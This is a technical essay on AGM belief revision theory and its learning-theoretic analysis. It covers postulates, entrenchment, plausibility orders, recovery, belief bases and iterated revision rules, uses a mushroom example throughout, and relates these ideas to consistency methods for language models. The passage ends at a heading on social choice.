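Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database that lists four facts: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. It follows that the bird is white, but the bird turns out to be black. Deleting all four facts would restore consistency, but would also discard a lot of information that may be good. Gärdenfors objects that information is "in general not gratuitous" (it doesn't come free), so one should not lose any unnecessarily. He calls this the criterion of informational economy.

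The criterion covers consequences as well as the listed facts. Someone who gives up "all European swans are white" still has to decide whether to keep weaker claims that followed from it, such as "all European swans except this one are white". Logic does not settle this, and Gärdenfors admits that the amount of information lost is hard to define. He and his co-authors therefore wrote postulates instead of trying to minimise a quantity.

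### Eight postulates for revision

Let $K$ be a belief set and $p$ a new statement. $Cn$ means "all the logical consequences of". Expansion, written $K+p$, adds $p$ to $K along with everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Revision, written $K*p$, also adds $p$ but keeps the result consistent. The notation follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
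|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent accepts the new statement. |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and $p$ together. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If $p$ does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent gives up nothing. |
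| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K*p = K*q$ | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | $K*(p \wedge q) \subseteq (K*p)+q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together gives nothing beyond revising by $p$ and then adding $q$. |
| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K*p$, then $(K*p)+q \subseteq K*(p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ fits with the result of revising by $p$, learning both together gives everything that revising by $p$ and then adding $q$ does. |

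The last two are the least obvious. The philosopher Hans Rott proved that, given the other six, they are equivalent to requiring that revising by "$p$ or $q$" give the same result as revising by $p$, the same result as revising by $q$, or whatever those two results have in common. So a forager who learns that a mushroom is either a death cap or a destroying angel (another deadly species) should believe what she would have believed on learning it was a death cap, what she would have believed on learning it was a destroying angel, or only what she would have believed in both cases.

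The postulates cover only a single revision. They do not specify how the agent should rank its beliefs afterwards, which matters when it revises them again.

### Building revision out of contraction

Contraction, written $K \div p$, gives up $p$ without accepting its negation. The result must again be a belief set, and logically equivalent statements must again lead to the same result. The other basic postulates are:

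- **Inclusion:** $K \div p \subseteq K$. Contraction adds no beliefs.
- **Vacuity:** if $p \notin K$, then $K \div p = K$. Giving up something one doesn't believe changes nothing.
- **Success:** $p \notin K \div p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth.
- **Recovery:** $K \subseteq (K \div p)+p$. Giving up $p$ and then adding it back restores every original belief.

Two further postulates deal with giving up "$p$ and $q$". Any belief that survives giving up $p$ and also survives giving up $q$ must survive giving up the conjunction. If giving up the conjunction removes $p$, it must also remove every belief that giving up $p$ alone would have removed.

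The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of contraction:

$$K*p = (K \div \neg p)+p$$

The agent first gives up the negation of the new statement and then adds the statement. In the version of the mushroom case with an expert, the model believes "safe" and the rule that death caps are not safe, which together imply that the mushroom is not a death cap. The model has to give up that conclusion before it can add "death cap" without contradiction. Gärdenfors reports that a contraction satisfying all the contraction postulates, except possibly recovery, yields a revision satisfying all eight postulates in the table.

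To decide how much a contraction should remove, Alchourrón and his co-authors start from the remainders, the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. Keeping one whole remainder loses the least, but after a revision built this way, the agent has an opinion on every question the language can express. Someone who corrected one belief about a mushroom would also end up with a belief about whether it is raining in Lima. Keeping only what all the remainders share removes too much, because the revised agent then believes only the new statement and its consequences. Partial meet contraction, introduced in the 1985 paper, selects the best remainders and keeps what those have in common. The contractions that satisfy the six basic postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions.

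### Entrenchment

Calling some remainders "best" presupposes a ranking. Gärdenfors and Makinson supplied one in 1988 by ranking the beliefs themselves. Write $p \le q$ when $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$, meaning that the agent is at least as reluctant to give up $q$. An entrenchment ordering meets five conditions:

1. **Transitivity:** if $p \le q$ and $q \le r$, then $p \le r$.
2. **Dominance:** if $p$ implies $q$, then $p \le q$. An agent that gives up $q$ has to give up $p$ too, so giving up $p$ alone is the smaller loss.
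3. **Conjunctiveness:** $p \le (p \wedge q)$ or $q \le (p \wedge q)$. To give up "$p$ and $q$", it is enough to give up one of them.
4. **Minimality:** if $K$ is consistent, the statements outside $K$ are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
5. **Maximality:** only logical truths are at the top.

Dominance and conjunctiveness together make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Probabilities do not behave this way, since two uncertain statements are usually less likely to be true together than either is alone. A model's confidences therefore can't be used directly as an entrenchment ordering. The condition also makes this theory different from BeliefBank's solver, in which several weak answers can outweigh a strong one. Under entrenchment, no number of weakly held beliefs adds up to a strongly held one. This protects the strong answer, but a hundred independent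 observations could be given up to keep a single belief ranked slightly higher.

The ordering determines the contraction. A belief $q$ survives giving up $p$ if

$$p < (p \vee q)$$

where $<$ means "strictly less entrenched than". (If $p$ is a logical truth, nothing goes.) The "or" makes this test hard to read. Rott found a simpler one that produces exactly the same revisions: to revise by $p$, keep every belief strictly more entrenched than $\neg p$, then add $p$ and draw the consequences.

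In the mushroom example, the model has to give up the belief "it is not a death cap". Suppose two models hold the same beliefs but rank them differently, with higher numbers for more entrenched beliefs.

| Belief | Ordering A | Ordering B |
|---|---|---|
| If it is a death cap, it is not safe | 2 | 1 |
| It is safe to eat | 1 | 2 |
| It is not a death cap | 1 | 1 |
| **After learning that it is a death cap** | **not safe; keeps the rule** | **safe; drops the rule** |

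In both orderings, only beliefs ranked above 1 survive. Under ordering A, only the rule survives, and it combines with "death cap" to imply that the mushroom is not safe. Under ordering B, only "safe to eat" survives, so the model ends up believing that the mushroom is a death cap and is safe to eat. Both revisions satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

Gärdenfors thought an agent should hold on to beliefs with more explanatory power, so laws of nature should generally outrank single facts. This favors ordering A, but the five conditions don't require it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) observes that the theory needs an ordering but gives limited guidance on where to get one.

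### Choosing the most plausible worlds

The same theory has a second form, which is often easier to work with. Instead of ranking beliefs, rank worlds by how plausible they are. The ranking must be complete, so that any two worlds are either tied or one is more plausible. It must also be faithful to $K$, which means that the most plausible worlds are exactly those in which everything in $K$ is true. To revise by $p$, look only at the worlds where $p$ is true, take the most plausible of these, and believe whatever is true in all of them. In symbols,

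$$[K*p] = \min([p], \preceq_K)$$

where $[p]$ is the set of worlds in which $p$ is true and $\preceq_K$ is the plausibility order, with more plausible worlds lower. To give up $p$ without accepting its negation, the agent keeps the worlds it already considered possible and adds the most plausible ones in which $p$ is false.

Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a version of this picture, with worlds arranged in spheres around the current beliefs, produces exactly the same revisions as entrenchment. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later stated the result in the form above. In a language with finitely many basic statements, a revision rule satisfies the eight postulates if and only if, for every belief set, some faithful order of this kind produces its revisions. The ranking of worlds and the ranking of beliefs can be translated into each other. A belief's entrenchment depends on the most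 plausible world in which the belief is false, and the less plausible that world is, the more entrenched the belief.

Before the expert speaks, the model's beliefs fit only world 3, where the mushroom is safe and is not a death cap. The table ranks the four worlds under orderings A and B and a third ordering, C. A lower number means a more plausible world.

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
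| 3: not a death cap, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: not a death cap, not safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2: death cap, not safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1: death cap, safe | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When the model learns that the mushroom is a death cap, only worlds 1 and 2 remain, and it moves to the lower-ranked one, which is world 2 under A and world 1 under B.

Under ordering C, "safe to eat" has entrenchment 1, because it is false in world 4, and the rule has entrenchment 2, because it is false only in world 1. The revised model moves to world 1, so it keeps "safe to eat" and drops the more entrenched rule. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott uses a corresponding example against the usual description of the theory, given by Gärdenfors and many others, that the agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs.

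The reason is that "safe" ranked low because the model thought it fairly plausible that this was some other poisonous mushroom, which the expert has just ruled out. AGM revision depends on how plausible a safe death cap is compared with an unsafe one, or equivalently on whether "if it is a death cap, it is safe" is more entrenched than "if it is a death cap, it is not safe". So a program that drops the lower-ranked of two conflicting statements is not carrying out AGM revision, even if the ranking is a proper entrenchment ordering.

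### How little the postulates require

Rott also doubts that the theory minimises change at all. Suppose one revision counts as smaller than another if the beliefs it adds or removes are a proper subset of those the other adds or removes. Then whenever the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, no possible revision is smaller than any other, because keeping more of the old beliefs always brings in more new ones. For example, one model might accept only "death cap" and its consequences, while another also concludes "not safe". The second keeps the rule, which the first loses, but it also gains a belief that the first lacks, "this is a death cap and is not safe".

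The postulates alone barely constrain what to keep in a conflict. When $p$ contradicts $K$, $K+p$ is inconsistent and so contains every statement, which means inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity applies only when there is no conflict. Two well-known rules show how much freedom this leaves. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) defines both using plausibility orders.

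Full-meet revision treats all worlds outside the current beliefs as equally plausible. In the mushroom example, worlds 1 and 2 tie, so the model believes that the mushroom is a death cap and has no view on whether it is safe. The model also loses all its other beliefs, even unrelated ones. For example, if it had believed that Paris is the capital of France, it would no longer believe this, because Paris is not the capital in some of the tied worlds. Rott calls such revisions amnesic, yet they satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Later logicians have proposed extra conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the input, and have shown that these are compatible with the postulates.

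Dalal's rule, which Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988, measures how far each world is from the current beliefs by counting the basic statements whose truth value differs:

$$D(K, r) = \min_{w \in [K]} |\text{Diff}(w, r)|$$

Here $r$ is the world being ranked, $w$ ranges over the worlds the agent currently considers possible, and $\text{Diff}$ is the set of basic statements on which $r$ and $w$ differ. Worlds at a smaller distance are more plausible. Dalal's rule keeps the belief about Paris because changing it would add an unnecessary difference.

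Dalal's rule does badly on the mushroom, though. World 1 differs from the starting point, world 3, on one basic statement ("death cap"), and world 2 differs on two ("death cap" and "safe"). The rule picks world 1, so the model concludes that the mushroom is an edible death cap. Because the rule counts changes to single facts, it favors the repair that breaks the connection between them.

The answer also depends on which statements count as basic. If we replace "it is safe" with "it is either a death cap or safe, but not both", the vocabulary still describes the same four worlds. The new statement is true in worlds 2 and 3 and false in worlds 1 and 4, so world 2 is now one step from the starting point and world 1 is two steps away. Dalal's rule now concludes that the mushroom is not safe. Extensionality doesn't prevent this change, because it only covers different wordings of the input within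 one vocabulary. Someone who is sure that death caps are not safe could instead revise by "this is a death cap, and death caps are not safe". Success then requires the model to choose world 2 under any ordering.

### The recovery dispute

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. It looks harmless in ordinary cases. If you stop believing that there is a dollar in your pocket and then find out that there is, you regain the beliefs you started with. Sven Ove Hansson's best-known counterexample concerns someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for that was the novel.

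This happens because a contraction that obeys recovery leaves conditional beliefs behind. The reader no longer believes that Cleopatra had a child, but she still believes that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter. When the reader learns that Cleopatra did have a child, she therefore believes in the son and daughter again. In a cruder case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and then hears that George is a shoplifter. Since a shoplifter is a criminal, the remaining conditional brings back the belief that George is a mass murderer.

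Gärdenfors defended recovery in 1982 as a reasonable requirement on giving up a belief and taking it back. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) lists several critics and the alternatives they built, but replacing recovery has proved difficult. A natural substitute is core-retainment, which requires that the agent lose a belief only if that belief helped imply the one it is giving up. For belief sets, core-retainment implies recovery, even though it seems much weaker. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* concludes that anyone who takes minimal change seriously needs some condition like recovery, despite the counterexamples.

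The best-known contraction without recovery is severe withdrawal, which keeps only the beliefs strictly more entrenched than the one the agent gives up. It uses Rott's simple test on its own instead of as a step in revision. It removes too much, because for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, even unrelated ones such as where your car is parked and who wrote *The Tempest*, giving up the more entrenched one also removes the other. If they are equally entrenched, giving up either removes both.

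Some of the disagreement may be about what contraction is for. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) accepts that recovery is open to question when someone changes her mind in response to information, but finds it entirely natural when she merely suspends a belief. That seems right in the Cleopatra example, because nothing has discredited the book if the reader only sets "Cleopatra had a child" aside for the sake of argument. Recovery becomes a problem when the reason for giving up the belief also undermines other beliefs, and a belief set does not record reasons.

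The dispute over recovery hardly matters for revision, because contractions with and without recovery can lead to identical revisions through the Levi identity, as happens with Rott's simple test. It would matter to someone who wants a model to stop asserting a claim without asserting the opposite.

### Belief bases

Hansson's solution was to contract the belief base, the list of explicitly held beliefs, instead of the belief set. Suppose you believe that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. The second belief implies the first, so to give up the first you must remove both from the list. If you then add back only "someone tossed the coin", the list doesn't imply that it landed heads. If you had contracted a belief set in a way that satisfies recovery, adding back the toss would also restore the belief that it landed heads.

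Recovery fails for belief bases, so a condition called relevance is used instead to limit what the agent gives up. If the agent removes $q$ from the base in order to give up $p$, then the original base must have a subset that contains everything the agent kept, does not imply $p$, and does imply $p$ once $q$ is added. The agent therefore keeps any belief that plays no part in implying $p$.

Bases are also much easier to store. A belief set is infinite, and the number of worlds doubles with every basic statement, so 100 basic statements give about $10^{30}$ worlds. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is still intractable in the worst case, and practical systems often have to approximate it. With a base, however, the result of a revision depends on how the agent writes its beliefs down. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, treat this as the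 main difference between Hansson's approach and the AGM tradition, in which two descriptions with the same meaning always lead to the same revision. This dependence on wording is a weakness for a language model, whose answers change when someone rewords a question.

### When the beliefs are inconsistent from the start

AGM revision describes how a consistent agent can stay consistent. The original mushroom model is inconsistent because it believes "death cap", "safe" and the rule all at once, so a plausibility order has no worlds to put first. Dalal's rule still gives a result for an inconsistent $K$, but $K*p$ then contains only the consequences of $p$. If this model learned that it was raining, it would become consistent by losing every belief that doesn't follow from the fact that it is raining. Contracting the belief set cannot help either, since all inconsistent belief sets are identical.

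Consolidation therefore works on a base. It contracts the base by a contradiction, written $\bot$, so that the remaining statements no longer imply one. The mushroom base has three remainders, one for each statement the model could drop:

- "death cap" and "safe", without the rule
- "death cap" and the rule, without "safe"
- "safe" and the rule, without "death cap"

If one of these is clearly best, the model keeps it. If the two that contain the rule are equally good and better than the third, the model keeps only what they share, which is the rule. It then holds no belief about what the mushroom is or whether it is safe. BeliefBank and Deductive Closure Training cannot reach this result, since they label every statement true or false. But if all three remainders are equally good, the model loses everything because they have nothing in common, so consolidation needs a ranking just as revision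 does.

Kernel contraction instead starts from the statements that cause the conflict. A kernel is a smallest set of statements that implies the thing to give up, here a contradiction. In *Local Diagnosis*, an incision function picks at least one statement from every kernel for removal. The mushroom base has a single kernel containing all three statements. Suppose the model also believes that this is a field mushroom and that a mushroom belongs to only one species. These two statements and "death cap" form a second kernel. Removing "death cap" resolves both conflicts. But an incision function may pick "death cap" from one kernel and "field mushroom" from the other and remove both, although removing "death cap" would have been enough. Partial meet contraction never produces that result, so kernel contraction is more general but less economical.

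### When the new information may be wrong

AGM revision also assumes that the input is right. Falakh and his co-authors say revision is for cases where the new information is correct beyond doubt and the old beliefs may be wrong. The success postulate expresses this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls success the most controversial of the basic revision postulates. If the identification comes from a stranger with a bad photograph rather than an expert, accepting it and revising other beliefs to fit is a poor policy.

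Hansson's semi-revision drops the assumption that the new statement is always accepted. The agent adds the statement to its base, which may create a contradiction, and then consolidates. With belief bases, the difference between trusting the input and doubting it is what the agent contracts by. Suppose the agent adds "death cap" to a base containing "safe" and the rule that death caps are not safe. If it contracts by "it is not a death cap", the only kernel is "safe" and the rule, so it must remove one of those and keep "death cap". If it contracts by $\bot$, the kernel contains all three, so it can remove the new statement instead.

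In other versions of the theory, the agent decides whether to accept the input before changing any beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises normally if the input belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise keeps its beliefs as they were. Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. If "death caps are not safe" were a core belief, the model would accept that this mushroom is a death cap and give up "safe", but it would reject a report that someone had found a death cap that was safe to eat.

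## Choosing revision rules by whether they reach the truth

The AGM postulates do not decide between orderings A and B. We can also judge a revision method by whether it leads to true beliefs. The philosopher Kevin Kelly finds it astounding that nobody had asked this about the rules proposed for rational belief revision. In the 1990s he and his colleagues began to compare these rules using formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can eventually work out from growing evidence. They judge rules by their long-run results, because any rule can go wrong on a single revision if the agent starts with misleading beliefs.

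### Revising more than once

Because the AGM postulates cover only a single revision, they let the model adopt an unrelated plausibility order after each revision. Suppose the model uses ordering A and starts in world 3, where the mushroom is safe and is not a death cap. An expert calls it a death cap, so the model moves to world 2. The next day she explains that she mixed up two specimens and this one is not a death cap. One would expect the model to believe again that the mushroom is safe. But the postulates also let it move to world 4 and believe that the mushroom is unsafe for some other reason that nobody has suggested.

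Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four postulates to prevent them. An earlier version of these postulates applied to belief sets and conflicted with AGM, so they made revision act on the agent's whole state $\Psi$, which includes its plausibility order, because two agents with the same beliefs may revise them differently. In the table, $\models$ means "implies" and $\equiv$ means "gives the same beliefs as".

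| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect on the ranking of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If $q \models p$, then $(\Psi*p)*q \equiv \Psi*q$ | If $q$ implies $p$, learning $p$ before $q$ makes no difference. | Worlds where $p$ is true keep their order. |
| C2 | If $q \models \neg p$, then $(\Psi*p)*q \equiv \Psi*q$ | If $q$ contradicts $p$, learning $p$ before $q$ makes no difference. | Worlds where $p$ is false keep their order. |
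| C3 | If $\Psi*q \models p$, then $(\Psi*p)*q \models p$ | If learning $q$ would lead the agent to believe $p$, it still does so after the agent has learned $p$. | A $p$-world that was more plausible than a not-$p$ world remains so. |
| C4 | If $\Psi*q \not\models \neg p$, then $(\Psi*p)*q \not\models \neg p$ | If learning $q$ would not lead the agent to reject $p$, it still does not after the agent has learned $p$. | A $p$-world that was at least as plausible as a not-$p$ world remains so. |

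Darwiche and Pearl proved that the conditions on beliefs and the conditions on worlds are equivalent. In the case of the mixed-up specimens, C2 requires the model to end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had only ever heard "not a death cap", so it again believes that the mushroom is safe. Lehmann (1998), in *A note on Darwiche and Pearl*, showed that C1 and C3 together imply that if learning $q$ would lead the agent to believe $p$, then learning $p$ first does not change what the agent believes after learning $q$.

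C2 is open to objection. Suppose you have no idea who went to a party, and a reliable friend tells you that Alice and Bob both went. Later you learn that Alice did not go. This contradicts what your friend said, so C2 requires you to believe only what you would have believed if she had told you nothing. You therefore lose your belief that Bob was there, even though you learned nothing new about Bob.

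### Three rules

Much of the work on learning compares three rules for changing the plausibility order after an observation:

- **Conditioning** deletes every world in which the observation is false and keeps the order of the rest.
- **Lexicographic revision** moves all the worlds in which the observation is true ahead of all those in which it is false, and keeps the order within each group.
- **Minimal revision** moves only the most plausible worlds in which the observation is true to the front, and leaves the order otherwise unchanged.

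Starting from the same order, all three rules lead to the same beliefs after one observation, so the AGM postulates can't be used to distinguish them. Lexicographic and minimal revision also satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates. Conditioning keeps the order among the worlds that remain, but an observation that is false in all of them leaves no worlds. Minimal revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993, takes minimal change furthest, since it is meant to preserve the agent's ranking of worlds as well as its beliefs.

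The rules give different results in the party example if your friend tells you about Alice and Bob in two separate sentences and you revise after each. When you then learn that Alice was not there, lexicographic revision keeps your belief that Bob was, but minimal revision drops it. Minimal revision moves all the worlds with Alice to the front after the first sentence, then moves only the world with both of them ahead of the others after the second. The worlds without Alice stay tied, whether or not Bob is in them, so the ranking does not record the evidence about Bob separately from the evidence about Alice.

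Kelly (1998) analysed revision rules proposed by Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and found that their power to learn depends sharply on such details. He suggested that learning power should constrain how revision rules are designed.

### Identification in the limit

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2018) starts with a set of possible worlds and a set of possible observations. Either set may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Each observation is true in some worlds and false in others, and no two worlds have exactly the same true observations.

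The agent receives an endless stream of observations, one at a time. A stream is sound for a world if every observation in it is true in that world. It is complete if every observation that is true in that world eventually appears in it. After each observation, the agent conjectures that the actual world is among those it now ranks as most plausible.

A method identifies a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it reaches a point after which it always names that world and no other. Mark Gold introduced this criterion in 1967 to study how a learner could infer a grammar from examples. The method may change its answer any finite number of times, and it need not detect when it has settled on the right one. A set of worlds is learnable if a single method identifies all of them.

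Some sets of worlds are not learnable by any method. Suppose a lamp flashes either a finite number of times or forever, and a learner can observe only that it has flashed at least $n$ times. If some number of flashes persuades the learner that the lamp will flash forever, the lamp might stop at exactly that number. It would be unfair to fault a revision rule for failing on such a set, so Baltag and colleagues ask whether a rule can learn every set that some method can learn. They call a rule universal if every learnable set has a starting order from which the rule identifies every world in the set.

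### The three-world case

Minimal revision can fail to reach the truth even when there are only three possible worlds. Suppose a forager wants to know which mushrooms grow in a wood, and she picks one each day. If she picks a death cap, she learns that death caps grow there (observation $p$). If she picks a field mushroom, she learns that field mushrooms do (observation $q$). No single find can show that a species is absent.

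- In world $u$, only death caps grow there, so only $p$ is true.
- In world $t$, only field mushrooms grow there, so only $q$ is true.
- In world $s$, both grow there, so $p$ and $q$ are both true.

If $u$ is the actual world, the forager finds death caps every day forever. These finds are also compatible with $s$, so she can settle on $u$ only if she initially ranked it above $s$. By the same argument, she must rank $t$ above $s$. Suppose she starts with $t$ first, $u$ second and $s$ last, and that both species in fact grow in the wood. The table gives her ranking after each find, with the most plausible world first.

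| Find | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $t, u, s$ | $t, u, s$ | $t, u, s$ |
| Death cap | $u, s$ | $u, s, t$ | $u, t, s$ |
| Field mushroom | $s$ | $s, t, u$ | $t, u, s$ |
| Death cap | $s$ | $s, u, t$ | $u, t, s$ |

Conditioning and lexicographic revision reach the truth on the second find and stay there, but minimal revision never reaches it. Each death cap moves $u$ to the front and each field mushroom moves $t$ to the front, but $s$ stays in last place because a more plausible world always fits the latest find. If both species keep turning up, the forager alternates between $u$ and $t$ forever. If she finds one death cap and then only field mushrooms, she settles on $t$, which is also wrong. Starting with $s$ tied with $u$ or $t$ does not help, because finds that fit both tied worlds can never separate them.

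Kelly calls this kind of limitation inductive amnesia. Under some strict versions of minimal change, an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past. The forager has to rank $u$ above $s$ to predict that a wood where she has found only death caps will keep yielding only death caps. But if she then finds a field mushroom, she forgets that she ever found a death cap. She could avoid forgetting by ranking $s$ first, but she would then believe that both species grow in every wood, no matter how many death caps she found in a row.

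### Universality, and the starting order it needs

Baltag and colleagues proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that minimal revision is not. The same researchers had already extended the result for conditioning to narrower questions in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016). An agent often needs to answer only one question, such as whether death caps grow in the wood, and it can do this by answering "no" until it finds one. They proved that if any method can eventually answer a question correctly, conditioning can too. Since conditioning satisfies the AGM postulates, they conclude that the postulates don't prevent learning, contrary to some earlier claims. The failure of minimal revision is therefore evidence against preserving as much of the plausibility order as possible, not against AGM itself.

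Universality guarantees that a suitable starting order exists, but not that the agent has it. For conditioning and lexicographic revision, each world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of observations that are all true in that world and otherwise only in less plausible worlds. In the wood, a single death cap can be the tell-tale for $u$, provided $u$ ranks above $s$. A forager who starts with $s$ as the most plausible world never learns $u$ under any of the three rules. Baltag and colleagues connect this requirement with Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, since ranking worlds by simplicity can give a suitable order. A language model's starting order, if it has one, comes from its training text, and nobody has checked it for tell-tales.

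With infinitely many worlds, the starting order may also need to have no most plausible world. Suppose surveys of the wood give only upper limits, such as "at most 12 species grow here". If there are in fact 7, the surveyor will eventually see "at most 7", but no survey will ever rule out 3. The surveyor can learn the number by always guessing the lowest limit so far. A surveyor who keeps a belief for as long as it fits the data can do this only by ranking 8 as more plausible than 7, 9 as more plausible than 8, and so on without end. Baltag and colleagues proved that no conservative rule of this kind is universal if the starting order must always have a most plausible world. The problem disappears if the negation of every possible observation is also a possible observation. Conditioning and lexicographic revision then succeed from any order that lists the worlds as first, second, third and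 so on.

### Where minimal revision succeeds

The three-world case shows that minimal revision can fail, but not how often it does. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) proved that it can learn any set of worlds that is finitely identifiable, meaning that a learner could wait for enough evidence and then name the actual world once, with certainty. This is possible exactly when every world has a finite set of observations that are all true in it and not all true in any other world. The wood is not finitely identifiable, because everything the forager could observe in $u$ she could also observe in $s$.

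The proof starts from an order that ranks all worlds as equally plausible. Every observation is true in the actual world, so no other world ever becomes more plausible than it. Any other world becomes less plausible than the actual world the first time the agent observes something that is false there, and it remains less plausible from then on. Once the agent has seen enough, the actual world alone is the most plausible.

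Minimal revision therefore also works whenever there are finitely many worlds and the agent can observe the negation of anything it can observe. If the forager could observe that no death caps grow in the wood, minimal revision would work for the three worlds. The four-world counterexample claimed by Baltag and colleagues does not conflict with this result, because the negations of its observations are not observable. Gierasimczuk had shown in 2010 that when there are infinitely many worlds, minimal revision can fail even if negations are observable. Minimal revision can also work without finite identifiability. If the forager's only options are "only field mushrooms" and "both species", it succeeds as long as she starts by believing the first.

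These guarantees are weaker than they look because they again depend on the starting order. In the original mushroom example, suppose the model can observe whether the mushroom is a death cap and whether it is safe. According to Baccini and colleagues, minimal revision can learn all four worlds only if it starts with no preference among them. The model in the earlier examples did have preferences. Suppose it starts with ordering A, and the mushroom is a poisonous species other than the death cap. The model first observes that the mushroom is not a death cap. It already believed this, so minimal revision changes nothing. It then repeatedly observes that the mushroom is not safe. Worlds 2 and 4 were tied in ordering A, so the model moves both to the front and no longer believes that the mushroom is not a death cap. Lexicographic revision avoids this problem because the first observation moves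 world 4 ahead of world 2.

Simulations give a rough idea of how much the choice of rule matters. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) generated random problems with about five worlds and twelve possible observations, and gave each agent a random starting order. In series of 200 tests, conditioning identified the actual world 94 to 98 percent of the time, lexicographic revision 97 to 99 percent, and minimal revision 77 to 82 percent. Some of the problems were not learnable by any method. The problems were tiny and did not come from any real task, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages.

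### When some observations are false

So far, we have assumed that every observation is true. To allow for mistakes, Baltag and colleagues define a fair stream, which is complete but may contain finitely many false observations, as long as the agent later observes the negation of each one. This assumes that negations are observable.

Conditioning fails at once. The first false observation deletes the actual world, and nothing can bring it back.

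Lexicographic revision remains universal, because a correction erases the effect of the mistake. Suppose the model starts with ordering A and receives a false report that the mushroom is a death cap, then a true report that it is safe, and finally a correction that it is not a death cap. Its ranking of the worlds, from most to least plausible, is then 3, 4, 1, 2. The ranking would be the same if the model had received only "safe" and "not a death cap".

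Minimal revision loses even its guarantee for finite problems with negations. Baccini and colleagues give an example that can be applied to the mushroom. The model starts by ranking the four worlds equally, and the mushroom is a death cap and unsafe. The model receives two false reports, "safe" and then "not a death cap". It then receives "death cap", followed only by "not safe" from then on, so both errors are corrected. But when "not safe" first arrives, the two worlds in which the mushroom is unsafe are still tied, because no earlier report moved either of them. The model therefore comes to believe that the mushroom is unsafe, but from then on has no belief about whether it is a death cap.

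This is a strong argument for lexicographic revision if errors are rare and someone corrects them. But in text written by many people, popular misconceptions and their corrections both keep appearing. Lexicographic revision always accepts the latest report, so the agent keeps changing its mind as long as the reports keep contradicting each other. *Iterated belief revision* (2025), which compares rules by the plausibility orders they can produce, also proves that once lexicographic revision has ranked one world above another, it never makes them equally plausible, so the agent can't become neutral between them.

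Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* that an agent with noisy observations should not have to believe each one. One simple way to resist noise is to revise a belief only after a contradicting observation has occurred several times. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk treat this as a model of confirmation bias and prove that it makes all three rules strictly less powerful on sound and complete streams, since the agent may ignore a true observation that appears only once. The loss disappears if every true observation recurs infinitely often. Other approaches weigh the reliability of each source or use Bayesian updating to adjust degrees of belief.

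### The distance from theory to training

Identification in the limit sets no deadline, so a method that gives false answers for the first billion observations and true ones from then on meets the criterion just as well as one that is right from the second observation. The theorems can therefore eliminate a revision rule that would never reach the truth, but they can't show that another rule will reach it soon enough to be useful. They also assume that the actual world is among those the agent considers, and Baccini and colleagues deliberately ignore limits on computation.

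These theorems cover only observations about the world. If an agent also revises on information about what it or others believe, its beliefs may never settle, even if all of that information is true. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (2011) gives conditions under which they do. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) calls for a principled way of choosing a revision rule to suit the context, which seems sensible given how much the results depend on the kind of evidence available.

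For training, the most important assumption behind the universality theorems is that there is a stream of evidence. Internal Coherence Maximization revises a model's statements in the light of its other statements, as does Deductive Closure Training when it starts from the model's own statements. Neither procedure has anything equivalent to a sound and complete stream, so the theorems give no reason to expect them to reach the truth. The version of Deductive Closure Training that takes new facts from a trusted source comes closest to meeting the assumption. But it would still have to process the facts one after another and carry over the right plausibility order each time, and Akyürek and colleagues did not design or test it to do that.

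## Treating a contradiction as a disagreement between sources

The people who wrote a model's training text had their own evidence and often disagreed, which may be one reason the model contradicts itself. Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' votes or opinions, shows that a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent.

### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

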